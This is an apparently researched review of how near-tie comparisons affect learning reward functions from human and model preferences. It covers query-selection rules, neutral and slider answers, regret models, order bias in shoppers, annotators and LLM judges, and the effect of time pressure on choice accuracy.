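Engineers who train robots on people's preferences show people clips of movement instead of text. A person watches two *trajectories*, or sequences of movements, and picks the better one. A program uses these choices to fit a *reward function*, which gives every trajectory a score, and the robot then plans movements that score highly. The score is often a weighted sum of features, and the person's choices determine the weights. For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from the lane centre and from other cars.

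Comparing clips of a robot is often more practical than demonstrating the right movement. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes an experiment in which 15 people trained a robot arm in two ways. In one, they steered it through five demonstrations with a keyboard. In the other, they gave one demonstration and then chose between trajectories 15 times. Many struggled with the steering, and the group judged that the second method produced the better robot.

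Few people will answer hundreds of questions about a robot, so the program usually uses earlier answers to choose each new pair of movements. Its selection rule therefore determines how many closely matched pairs a person sees.

### Which pair to show next

Suppose someone's preferred speed for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would in theory rule out half the range, but nobody could see the difference. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a popular rule called *volume removal* tends to produce such questions. The rule searches for the pair of clips whose predicted chances of being chosen are closest to 50–50. Two identical clips are a perfect match, and the rule works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other pair.

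Bıyık and colleagues replace it with *information gain*:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 answer and 0 for a certain one, and w is the person's weights. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the program. The second is how unpredictable it would remain even if the weights were known, because people's choices are noisy. The average covers all the weights that the program has not ruled out.

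For example, suppose the program assigns equal probabilities to a person wanting the robot to move slowly and wanting it to move quickly. The volume-removal score in the table is one minus the sum of the squares of the answers' predicted probabilities.

| Pair of clips | Someone who wants slow movement picks the first | Someone who wants fast movement picks the first | Volume removal | Information gain, in bits |
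|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Slightly different speeds | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Very different speeds | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Second clip ends in a crash | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 |

Volume removal cannot distinguish between the first three pairs. Information gain favours movements with very different speeds, where the program cannot predict the person's choice but the person will have little trouble making it.

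The rule rejects pairs that would be near-ties whatever the person wanted, but it allows other close pairs. Once the program has a fairly good estimate of the weights, it can predict the person's choice when the gap is wide, so only closer pairs can refine the estimate further. At that stage, untimed choices are most informative near a tie.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question, based for example on the time a person needs to answer it, and stop when the penalty outweighs the value of every remaining pair. If near-ties take longer to answer, a time penalty would count against them twice, but the researchers did not test one. In one set of simulations, every question had the same penalty, and in another, the penalty was lower for pairs that differ mainly in one feature. The second version treats trade-offs between features as a separate source of difficulty, much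 as Shubatt and Yang do for goods and lotteries.

The researchers assumed the logistic choice curve used in the calculation instead of measuring it. If people are noisier than the curve implies, the program will overestimate how much information its questions provide. A pair with a predicted 95–5 split has an estimated value of 0.71 bits, but it yields only 0.16 bits if people actually split 73–27. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as accurate as their model of the person. They also claimed a mathematical guarantee for choosing one question at a time in this way, but the 2020 paper, which reports the same experiments at greater length, states that information gain provides no such guarantee.

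### What people reported and what researchers simulated

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants compared trajectories of a simulated car and of a simulated machine that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve compared movements of a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. In each task, participants made 30 forced choices, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each pair. After every choice, they rated how easy it was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

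Participants found the information-gain pairs significantly easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs, though this difference was significant only for the car and the tossing machine, not for the Fetch. People can evidently notice when a pair is hard, but the experiment did not measure whether they also answer hard pairs less consistently. The researchers had asked participants to rank the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers.

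For the car and the tossing machine, participants finally compared the best trajectory under each of the two fitted reward functions, and significantly preferred the one from information gain. Volume removal would have done worse even with perfectly consistent people, because the answer to a pair of identical clips carries no information. Less noise in the answers could also explain part of the preference.

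The paper's results on wrong answers and learning speed come from simulated people. A wrong answer means picking the clip with the lower true reward, so researchers can count wrong answers only when they have invented the reward themselves. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 reward functions at random for each task and generated answers from the logistic curve. Information gain needed fewer questions than volume removal to approach the true weights in all four simulated tasks. It also produced fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Pairs picked at random produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so the excess of hard questions came largely from volume removal.

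Like simulated response times, these simulated answers cannot show whether real people follow the assumed curve. The simulated people make more mistakes on close pairs only because of the formula used to generate their answers.

*MAPL* (2026) uses a language model in place of a human annotator. The model compares trajectories of a four-legged robot, 20 pairs at a time, and may answer that two are equally preferable. The prompts specify what should count, such as how often a foot slips. The model works from recorded states of the robot instead of watching it move, so it can respond to differences that a person would never see. Any inconsistency in its answers would come from the model and its prompt, and researchers would still have to ask people to learn how closely matched movements affect human choices.

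### Answers of "about equal"

Instead of avoiding near-ties, researchers can let people report them. In some of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues added an "About Equal" answer. The probability of choosing a clip whose reward is Δ higher than the other's (or lower, if Δ is negative) is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(δ − Δ))

where δ represents the smallest difference a person perceives. "About Equal" takes whatever probability remains. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary logistic curve and nobody gives the neutral answer. The researchers set δ to 1, which implies the following figures.

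| Reward gap | Picks the worse clip when forced | Picks the worse clip when "About Equal" is available | Answers "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% | 22% |
| 4 | 2% | 1% | 4% |

The neutral answer more than halves the mistakes at moderate gaps, so the simulated people predictably made fewer wrong choices when they had it. The assumption seems optimistic compared with Duffy and Smith's experiment with lines, in which people seldom chose indifference even when they were guessing, and having that option barely improved their other choices. But choosing indifference in that experiment meant a coin flip that affected their pay, and someone training a robot might use a neutral answer more freely.

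In *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016) let people give a neutral answer when comparing two options. Their program, CLAUS, takes this as a sign that the person likes the options about equally. Their user study suggested that CLAUS needs fewer questions than programs that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy.

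Holladay and colleagues designed CLAUS for robots, but in this evaluation they asked people which of two lines was longer. Lines gave them a known right answer, which robot movements lack. The result therefore supports using neutral answers in perceptual judgments, but it may not carry over to preferences between movements. The noise in CLAUS is again an assumption. The researchers specified that it varies from pair to pair, and that the neutral answer becomes less likely as the squared difference in cost grows.

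They also compared two labels for the neutral button, "I am not sure" and "About Equal", because they expected the wording to affect performance. The labels can mean different things, since a person may be unsure whether a fast, risky movement is better than a slow, safe one without thinking them about equal. If a program treats that doubt as evidence that the movements are close in value, it will learn the wrong weights. Letting people defer a choice between headsets raises a similar problem, because they may defer when the options are close or when they find the decision hard for some other reason.

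### Answers on a slider

A slider lets people state how strongly they prefer one trajectory on a finer scale than "slightly" or "much" better. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) used a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to +1, a strong preference for the other, in steps of 0.1. In the paper's model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward between the two trajectories until it reaches either end, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ shifts the position.

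Unlike the studies above, this one estimated the amount of noise, σ, from people's answers. Three pilot participants each answered 30 questions. The researchers fitted each person's weights to 20 of the answers using many values of σ and kept the value that best predicted the other 10. That value was 0.35, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1. In the model, someone whose preference should put the slider at 0.1 will move it to the wrong side of zero about a third of the time. That chance falls to 6% at 0.5 and about 0.1% at 1.

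These rates may overstate people's inconsistency, because σ includes every prediction error, whatever its cause. If a participant cares about something that is not among the features, or if 20 answers are too few to determine the weights, σ rises even if the person would give the same answers again. Asking about the same pairs again would have separated these causes from inconsistency. Wilde and colleagues take the high estimate as a sign that their model may be inaccurate.

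In the main experiments, people watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. The trajectories differed in the drink chosen, their speed and height, the position of a pan and whether the drink passed over the pan. Eighteen people took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second. They gave ten answers for each method, and the researchers tested how well the fitted reward functions predicted ten further slider positions.

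| Answers used for fitting | Choice of pairs | Log-likelihood of ten new slider answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options (first experiment) | Random | −51.2 |
| Slider (first experiment) | Random | −36.2 |
| Slider (first experiment) | Information gain | −29.7 |
| Three options (second experiment) | Information gain | −46.0 |
| Slider (second experiment) | Information gain | −28.8 |

Higher scores are better, so the slider clearly beat the three options (the two trajectories and "About Equal"). But if the scores use natural logarithms, a forecast that gave all 21 slider positions the same probability would score about −30. Even the best reward functions barely improved on that. Much of the slider's advantage may therefore come from avoiding confident wrong predictions rather than from capturing how strong each preference was.

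The comparison may also be biased against the three-option answers. The model treats them as a slider with only three positions, so in the model a person picks a trajectory only when their noisy preference is more than halfway to the end of the scale. The model will overestimate the strength of preference of anyone who picks a trajectory they only slightly prefer.

Participants found the three options easier than the slider, rating them 4.5 out of 5 versus 3.8 in the first experiment and 4.6 versus 3.6 in the second. They did not find the slider significantly more expressive, and they were about equally satisfied with the final trajectories from both methods.

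### Total reward or good decisions

A pair is a near-tie only according to some account of what makes a clip good. Most researchers in this field, including Christiano and colleagues in 2017, have assumed that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people respond instead to how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure *regret*. When each action has a predictable result,

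regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward still obtainable from a given position by acting as well as possible.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the total-reward model predicts a 50–50 split. The first clip ends at a value of −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends at −7, so its regret is 4. The regret model puts this difference into the logistic curve and predicts a 98% chance that people prefer the first clip.

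The two models can also differ on which clip is better. Knox and colleagues describe two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, but the researchers suspect most people would prefer its driving.

They collected people's choices in a grid world, a simple simulated task of moving from square to square, and found that regret predicted the choices better than total reward did. This is evidence about how to measure the gap, but weaker evidence about noise, since both models assume the same logistic curve. A researcher who used total reward would still misjudge the noise, because pairs like the one above would count as ties, and people's firm agreement on them would look like surprising consistency. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences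 and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related error, fitting a total-reward model to choices that people based on regret.

Judging clips by regret also requires people to recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues expect to be harder for those with less expertise. An expert may find one of two chess openings clearly better, while a beginner finds them equally good. Similarly, a pair of clips could be a near-tie for a beginner but not for an expert.

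Noise in choices can be useful because the frequency of mistakes reflects the size of the gaps between clips, while perfectly consistent choices give only their order. Knox and colleagues prove that if people chose by total reward without any noise, even an unlimited number of choices might not reveal which behaviour is best.

### Viewing time and unseen differences

A person can compare two snacks at a glance, but a clip of a robot moving takes time to play. If two cars drive identically for four seconds and then one swerves, viewers have no basis for choosing until the swerve, however strongly they dislike swerving. Response time therefore depends on when the difference appears as well as on how much it matters to the viewer. It may also depend on the features being compared, since a slow movement takes longer to show than a fast one.

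A fixed playing time would do little harm on its own, like any other constant non-decision time, and developers could exclude it by starting the timer when the clips end. But people can decide while they watch, so many easy pairs would have almost the same recorded time, and the time curve would flatten where the gaps are widest. Wilde and colleagues gave participants a button that restarted both videos together. The number of restarts might be a useful sign of hesitation, like the extra looks that people took at closely matched lines.

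Still pictures let people compare robot movements without waiting for each one to play out. In *CRED* (2026), people chose between routes drawn as arrows over an image of the robot's surroundings. An arrow shows the whole route at once, but not every hesitation or jerk along it.

Neither Bıyık and colleagues nor Wilde and colleagues report how long people took to choose or whether they gave the same answer when shown the same pair again. Their results therefore can't be compared with the response times and reversal rates for lines and lotteries.

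People also sometimes fail to see how two movements differ. One participant in the 2020 experiment found the pairs tricky to interpret and wanted help seeing, for example, which trajectory better avoided a collision. This person may have cared a great deal about collisions. A reversal on such a pair would be a perceptual mistake, as with lines, and slower playback or a second camera might prevent it. Neither would help someone who sees both movements clearly and likes them equally. The yes-or-no question about whether people can tell the options apart helps distinguish these cases, but fitting a reward function to the choices alone does not.

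The size of the gap is also uncertain, because researchers usually compute it from a reward function fitted to the same person's choices. This is again circular, and the reward function can include only the features that the researchers thought to measure. In a study with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's total true reward above the animation to help with ambiguous pairs. For these pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

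The displayed totals could also hide inconsistency. The instructions discouraged volunteers from answering that two clips were equal and offered the totals as a tie-breaker. A volunteer who relied on the totals whenever they could not decide would give the same answer to a near-tie every time, even with no preference between the movements.

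## Position and order when options are nearly equal

*Order bias* is a tendency to favour an option because of its place on a shelf or screen, or in a sequence. It can also make people's choices between nearly equal options look consistent.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in shops, presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

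*Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, quotes the share for each position from a later paper by Wilson and Nisbett. The counts below are the only whole numbers out of 52 that round to those shares.

| Position | Share of choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 12% | 6 |
| Centre left | 17% | 9 |
| Centre right | 31% | 16 |
| Far right | 40% | 21 |

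If every position had been equally attractive, a split at least this uneven would have occurred only about 1.4% of the time. However, Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to manipulate the garments' smell, so it deserves a little less confidence than a planned result.

Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly. They suggest that shoppers habitually look around before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

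Another 378 people chose among four different nightgowns, and they also picked the one on the far right disproportionately often. Nisbett and Wilson describe the effect as quite large only for the stockings. This would fit with position mattering more when options are tied, but the paper gives no figures for the nightgowns.

### The favoured place varies

The psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in southern California supermarkets favoured the middle row of identical products. When a shop stocked a product in three rows, shoppers took 52% of their items from the middle one. Nakajima and colleagues repeated his study in Japan and found a bias to the right. With two rows, 54% of the items came from the right one. With four, the shares from left to right were 21%, 23%, 27% and 29%, a much weaker bias than with the stockings. A shopper who took three packets from one row counted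 three times, so the data contain fewer independent choices than items.

Reach may explain part of the bias in shops. In an earlier experiment by Nakajima and other colleagues, participants took goods from the shelves of a mock shop while wearing a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which was really meant to influence which hand they used. Those who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right and 8% from the far left. Those who used their left hand took 7% from the far right and 63% from the far left. An equally weighted average of the two groups would be about 35% for each end, which would hide the strong bias in each group. Reach is a less plausible explanation for the stockings, because people were judging quality and announcing their choice.

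Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, found the rightward bias in only one spatial arrangement. Nakajima and colleagues also cite two studies of shop shelves, one in real stores and one in a simulation, that found no horizontal bias. Bar-Hillel concludes in a 2011 survey, *Location, Location, Location*, that a bias towards the middle is the most common, though researchers have also recorded advantages for the first and last places. The first place is best on ballots, according to *Position effects in choice from simultaneous displays* (2015). A researcher who knows only that two options are nearly tied therefore cannot tell which place people will favour.

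### One option after another

When people compare two things in sequence, they often misjudge the first relative to the second. Psychologists call this the *time-order error*, which is negative when people underestimate the first item. In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Hellström asked people to choose between two colour patterns or two jingles presented one after the other, and found that the error was negative on average.

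His explanation is that people give the two items different weights. In a simplified version, the judged difference between the first and second items is

w₁(u₁ − r) − w₂(u₂ − r)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, u₁ and u₂ are the items' values, and r is a neutral reference level. Suppose the first item has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1.1. If both are 3 points above the reference level, the judged difference is 3 − 3.3 = −0.3, which favours the second. If both are 3 points below it, the difference is +0.3, which favours the first. Hellström's participants gave the second item more weight, and he suggests that the average pattern or jingle was above their reference level.

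The direction of the bias should therefore depend on whether people like the options. *Beware how you compare* (Englund and Hellström, 2013) summarises an experiment the pair published in 2012. People saw two options side by side and picked a statement such as "apple I like more than pear". They tended to prefer the left option, which they read first, when they liked both, and the right option when they disliked both. This is consistent with people giving more weight to the left option. Englund and Hellström at first attributed the difference in weight to position, but in the 2013 paper they attribute the effect to the direction in which people compare the options.

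*First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) reports results that do not fit this account. People who saw two options in quick succession favoured the first even when it was negative, in this case a criminal. Extra weight on a negative first option should have counted against it. It is therefore unclear whether the bias reverses when people dislike the options, but if it does, a study that mixes attractive and unattractive pairs could find no bias on average.

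### Adding order to the choice curve

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model to include order, much as a sports analyst might allow for home advantage. In logistic form,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ + γ)))

where p is the probability of choosing the option in the favoured place, Δ is how much more that option is worth than the other, and γ is the strength of the order bias. The table shows how often a person with γ = 0.4 chooses the better option.

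| βΔ | Better option in the favoured place | Better option in the other place | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 16 |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 8 |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 4 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded percentages. In the row for a tie, "better" means either option. The bias is equally strong in every row, but it changes fewer choices as the gap widens. Order can therefore affect the most choices near ties even if people rely on it no more than usual there.

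A γ of 0.4 is close to the value that the stocking results imply for neighbouring places. In the logistic model for several options, the difference between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. For the far right and far left pairs of stockings, this is ln(21/6), or 1.25, which is about 0.42 for each of the three steps to the right. For the two supermarket rows, the difference is only 0.17.

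The model assumes that γ is the same for every pair, which Englund and Hellström's results contradict. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes this assumption.

### A head start or a bias in drift

Two changes to the drift-diffusion model can produce an order bias. The running total might start closer to the boundary for the favoured place, or the favoured place might add a constant amount to the drift throughout the decision. With fixed boundaries at ±a, an extra drift of b gives exactly the formula above, with γ = 2ab. Looking longer at one place could produce this extra drift, because in Krajbich and colleagues' model the evidence moves towards the option a person is looking at.

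Choices alone hardly distinguish a biased starting point from a biased drift. With a = 1, a starting point of 0.2 and an extra drift of 0.2 both turn a tie into a 60–40 split. When βΔ = 3, people with the biased starting point choose the better option 98% of the time if it is in the favored position and 91% if it is not. With the biased drift, the figures are 97% and 93%.

Response times separate them better. On a tie, the two versions predict the following mean decision times, excluding non-decision time.

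| Source of the bias | Time to choose the favoured place | Time to choose the other place |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Extra drift of 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a head start, choices of the favoured place are faster because the total has less far to go. The bias is strongest among the quickest answers and fades among the slowest, because noise has more time to erase the initial advantage. With an extra drift, the favoured place gets 60% of both quick and slow answers.

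This test works only if the drift is otherwise the same on every occasion. If it varies, an extra drift towards the favoured place also makes choices of that place faster on average, and the bias again fades among slow answers. A researcher would then need to fit both versions to the full range of response times, preferably using pairs with different gaps between the options.

### Swapping the order

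A strong order bias can make people look consistent when they have no preference. Suppose γ = 2 and the two options are exactly tied. A person will choose the option in the favoured place 88% of the time, so two answers to the same pair will match 79% of the time if the order stays fixed. Someone with no order bias and a real preference of βΔ = 2 would also match 79% of the time. Showing the pair again with the places swapped distinguishes these two people.

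| | Same option, order fixed | Same option, order swapped | Favoured place both times, order swapped | Other place both times, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, γ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Tie, γ = 0.4 | 52% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Tie, γ = 2 | 79% | 21% | 78% | 1% |
| βΔ = 2, γ = 0 | 79% | 79% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

In the last row, "favoured place" simply means one of the two places, since the person favours neither.

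Swapping the options once cannot show that order decided a particular answer, because a person with no order bias will still pick the same place both times in half of all ties. But over many pairs, the imbalance between the last two columns reveals the bias. With enough answers in both orders, a researcher can also separate the bias from the preference. If people choose an option 80% of the time in one place and 65% in the other, the log odds are about 1.4 and 0.6. Their average, 1.0, is βΔ, and half the difference between them, 0.4, is γ.

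The same problem affects agreement between people. If all annotators see a tied pair in the same order and each has a γ of 2, any two of them will agree 79% of the time, which a developer could mistake for a clear quality gap. Randomising the order separately for each annotator would reduce their agreement to 50%. It also requires no extra judgments, whereas swapping requires a second judgment from the same person.

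Order could also explain some of the consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated 58.6% of their slight preferences after three days. If each answer appeared on the same side of the screen both times, a γ of about 0.9 would produce that repeat rate even if every pair were an exact tie.

### How strong is order bias among annotators?

The best evidence on how closeness relates to position comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which combined several annotators' judgments into one verdict on each pair of answers. The second answer won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of the second answer's lead came from pairs where the preference was slight.

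| Combined verdict | Second answer preferred | First answer preferred | Second answer's share of these verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 18.5% | 14.8% | 56% |
| Better or much better | 23.1% | 21.7% | 52% |

The researchers warn that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. But that should have given the second answers at least as large an advantage among the clear preferences, so the pattern points towards order bias. Annotators' helpfulness scores make this conclusion less certain. The second answer scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, either because the second answers were better or because order influenced the scores too.

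Annotators for HelpSteer3, the larger successor to this dataset, had almost no bias toward either side as a group. Wang and colleagues report a mean score of −0.003, compared with 0.065 in the earlier dataset, and the sampling error is only about 0.01. As with the shoppers who used different hands, though, individual annotators could have opposite biases that cancel out in the mean.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) randomised the placement of options. Its 530 participants chatted with four language models in four panels and then ranked them. Without order bias, each panel should have been ranked first 25% of the time. The actual figures, from the first panel to the last, were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, and only the last panel's advantage was statistically significant. Its odds of being ranked first were 1.19 times those of the first panel, equivalent to a γ of about 0.17. A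 bias of that size would turn a tie between two answers into a 54–46 split, about the same as between the two supermarket rows. The estimate averages over close and clear contests, so the bias may be larger for near-ties alone.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two randomly placed answers almost exactly 50% of the time. This doesn't rule out a position bias, because if the answers were shuffled after people had judged them, the split would be even whatever their bias.

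*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) found a small position bias in a related task, in which reviewers picked the astronomical images that most resembled a reference image. They tended to select images closer to the reference on the page. The bias was statistically significant but had little effect on the researchers' similarity scores.

These results fit the claim that order matters most when options are nearly tied, but even then it does not seem to be the main influence on most annotators' choices. If everyone had a γ of 0.17, a person judging a tied pair in both orders would pick the same position 50.4% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no bias. Order could still noticeably affect the totals from thousands of judgments, but it would explain very few individual reversals. The stockings experiment suggests that the bias can be much stronger, but it was small and used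 identical options.

### Automated judges

Developers also use language models instead of people to compare outputs. These models can be far more consistent than people when given the same pair in the same order, so order bias may be easy to miss. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), one model chose the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons, but swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5% to 8.8% of pairs.

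*PRIMEAPE* (2026) showed twelve judges each pair of options in both orders. On average, they chose whichever option came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Noise alone would make these two figures about equal. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided between 8% and 84% of choices, depending on the model, with a median of 40%. Such a bias can hide a strong preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time when order made no difference to its verdict, but only 63% overall.

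Order may decide a larger share of near-ties for these judges than for people. If a judge has a fixed order bias and almost no noise, order decides every pair whose quality gap is smaller than the bias and no other pairs. *AudioJudge* (2025) supports this idea, finding that a model's order bias was larger when people rated the two speech clips closer in quality. But *FiRE* (2026), which separated easy from hard comparisons of translations, concludes that difficulty and order bias are partly independent.

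Automated judges can also favour a different position from the one people favour. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant and rank the four chatbots after reading that person's conversations. It ranked the chatbot in the first panel top 33.8% of the time and the one in the last panel top 15.0% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. The human participants had slightly favoured the last panel, so a developer who used the simulated rankings to correct for order bias in the human rankings would make that bias worse.

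## Time pressure and pay per judgment

People choose more slowly and make more errors when two options are closely matched. Deliberately waiting for more evidence also slows them down, but it makes them more accurate. Developers cannot prevent some pairs of outputs from being close, but the deadlines and pay rates they set influence how long annotators wait for evidence.

### What extra time buys

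In the drift-diffusion model, a person in a hurry lowers the boundary and so chooses based on less evidence. The table compares boundaries of 1 and 2, using the formulas given earlier.

| Drift | Accuracy, boundary 1 | Accuracy, boundary 2 | Mean decision time, boundary 1 | Mean decision time, boundary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 60% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 88% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
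| 2 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At a drift of 0.1, the extra caution almost quadruples the decision time but improves accuracy by only 5 percentage points. At a drift of 0.5, it improves accuracy by 15 points, about the most it can at any drift. Hurrying therefore reduces accuracy most on moderately hard pairs. It has little effect on near-ties, because extra care barely improves those choices, or on very easy pairs, because people usually get them right even when they hurry.

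Lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 similarly raises the reversal rate only slightly at a drift of 0.1, from 48% to 49.5%. The rate rises much more at higher drifts, from 21% to 39% at a drift of 0.5 and from 4% to 21% at a drift of 1.

### Choosing snacks in half a second

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, tested how hurrying affected the choices of eight students at the California Institute of Technology. The students went without food for three hours, rated 50 snacks from −2 to 2 and then made 750 choices between two snacks. They did this in two sessions. The researchers told them to choose only when they were sure in one session and as quickly as possible in the other.

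The pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds, and the students chose by looking left or right, so even their unhurried choices were much faster than those in Krajbich and colleagues' snack experiment. The two snacks' ratings always differed by one to four points.

| | Choose when sure | Choose quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the higher-rated snack | 83.2% | 75.7% |
| Mean response time | 574 ms | 426 ms |
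| Mean response time, one-point gap | 616 ms | 433 ms |
| Mean response time, four-point gap | 517 ms | 401 ms |
| Fitted boundary | 0.102 | 0.060 |
| Fitted non-decision time | 379 ms | 350 ms |

Hurrying reduced the average response time by about a quarter, but most of the response time was spent seeing the pictures and moving the eyes. If the fitted estimates of this non-decision time are right, the time spent deciding fell by about 60%, from about 195 to 76 milliseconds.

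The fitted boundary fell for all eight students when they hurried. The drift also varied more from trial to trial, although this difference was not quite significant. Milosavljevic and colleagues suggest that people measure the value of the snacks less accurately when they have less time. If so, hurried people have worse evidence as well as less of it, and the calculations above, which change only the boundary, understate how much time pressure harms their choices.

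The fall in accuracy was not statistically significant either (p = 0.09), mainly because one student apparently became 14 points more accurate when hurrying. The individual results may contain a labelling error. Student 7's fitted non-decision time in the quick session is 351 milliseconds, longer than the student's mean response time of 325 milliseconds. Swapping the accuracy and response times of students 7 and 8 in that session would remove both this contradiction and the surprising improvement. Accuracy would then have fallen for seven of the eight students, and the average fall would be unchanged but statistically significant.

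Students were more accurate at a four-point gap than at a one-point gap in both sessions. Model calculations using each student's fitted values suggest that hurrying lowered accuracy by roughly ten percentage points at a one-point gap, but only one or two at a four-point gap. These estimates do not come from a direct comparison of the students' choices. The experiment included no pairs with equal ratings, so it does not test the prediction that hurrying does little harm on the closest pairs.

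Hurrying also weakened the effect of the gap on response time. Going from a one-point gap to a four-point gap shortened responses by 99 milliseconds when students waited until they were sure, but by only 32 milliseconds when they hurried. This gives developers who want to use response time as a signal of preference strength a reason not to rush annotators.

Milosavljevic and colleagues also tested whether the boundaries fall during each decision, as Fudenberg and colleagues propose. With or without time pressure, falling boundaries did not improve the fit once the model allowed the drift, starting point and non-decision time to vary between trials. But boundaries have little time to fall in half a second, so the result may not apply to slower choices.

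Hurrying can bring choices closer to people's ratings. In *Decision making: rational or hedonic?*, 60 people rated 50 items by how pleasant they were and then chose the ones they would do. People who had to hurry scored 42.8 and those who had time to decide scored 40.0, on a scale where 30 was chance and 50 meant always choosing the most pleasant item. People with more time may have considered things other than pleasure, so their departures from the ratings may not have been mistakes.

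In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp list three possible effects of hurrying on choices between gambles. People might choose less consistently, change their attitude to risk or use a different strategy. Only the first necessarily increases reversals, because people can follow a simple rule consistently even in a hurry.

### Do people spend too long on near-ties?

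Mistakes on near-ties are frequent but lose little money, because the two options are worth almost the same. Suppose someone has to make ten choices with a drift of 0.1, where the better option is worth 10p more, and ten with a drift of 1, where it is worth £1 more. If they use a boundary of 2 for the near-ties and 1 for the clearer pairs, they take 47 units of time in total and earn an average of £9.41 more than if they always chose the worse option. If they swap the boundaries, they take 29 units and earn £10.37 more.

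Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, report that participants tended to spend too long on choices with little to gain, even when the incentives favoured spending that time on choices with more to gain. Cutting people off when they took too long improved how they used their time. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, had also found that people spend time inefficiently when they are close to indifference, and that a simple intervention left them better off.

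A deadline can help even if nobody knows in advance which pairs are close, because close pairs are more likely to be undecided when it arrives. With a boundary of 2, a deadline after 4 units of time would interrupt 36% of choices with a drift of 0.1, but only 7% of those with a drift of 1. The deadline works like a sudden version of the falling boundary that Fudenberg and colleagues recommend.

Deliberating for a long time over a near-tie can be rational. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The allocation of time in decision-making*, assume that people start with noisy estimates of value and improve them by thinking for longer. Someone who allocates time well should therefore decide sooner when one option is clearly better. Their model explained 54% of the variance in average decision time, though averaging removes much of the variation in individual decisions.

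Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, varied the cost of time in a laboratory experiment. They conclude that neither taking longer over small-stakes decisions nor making more mistakes on slow decisions shows that people are irrational. As in Fudenberg and colleagues' account, people may need that time to discover that the options are close.

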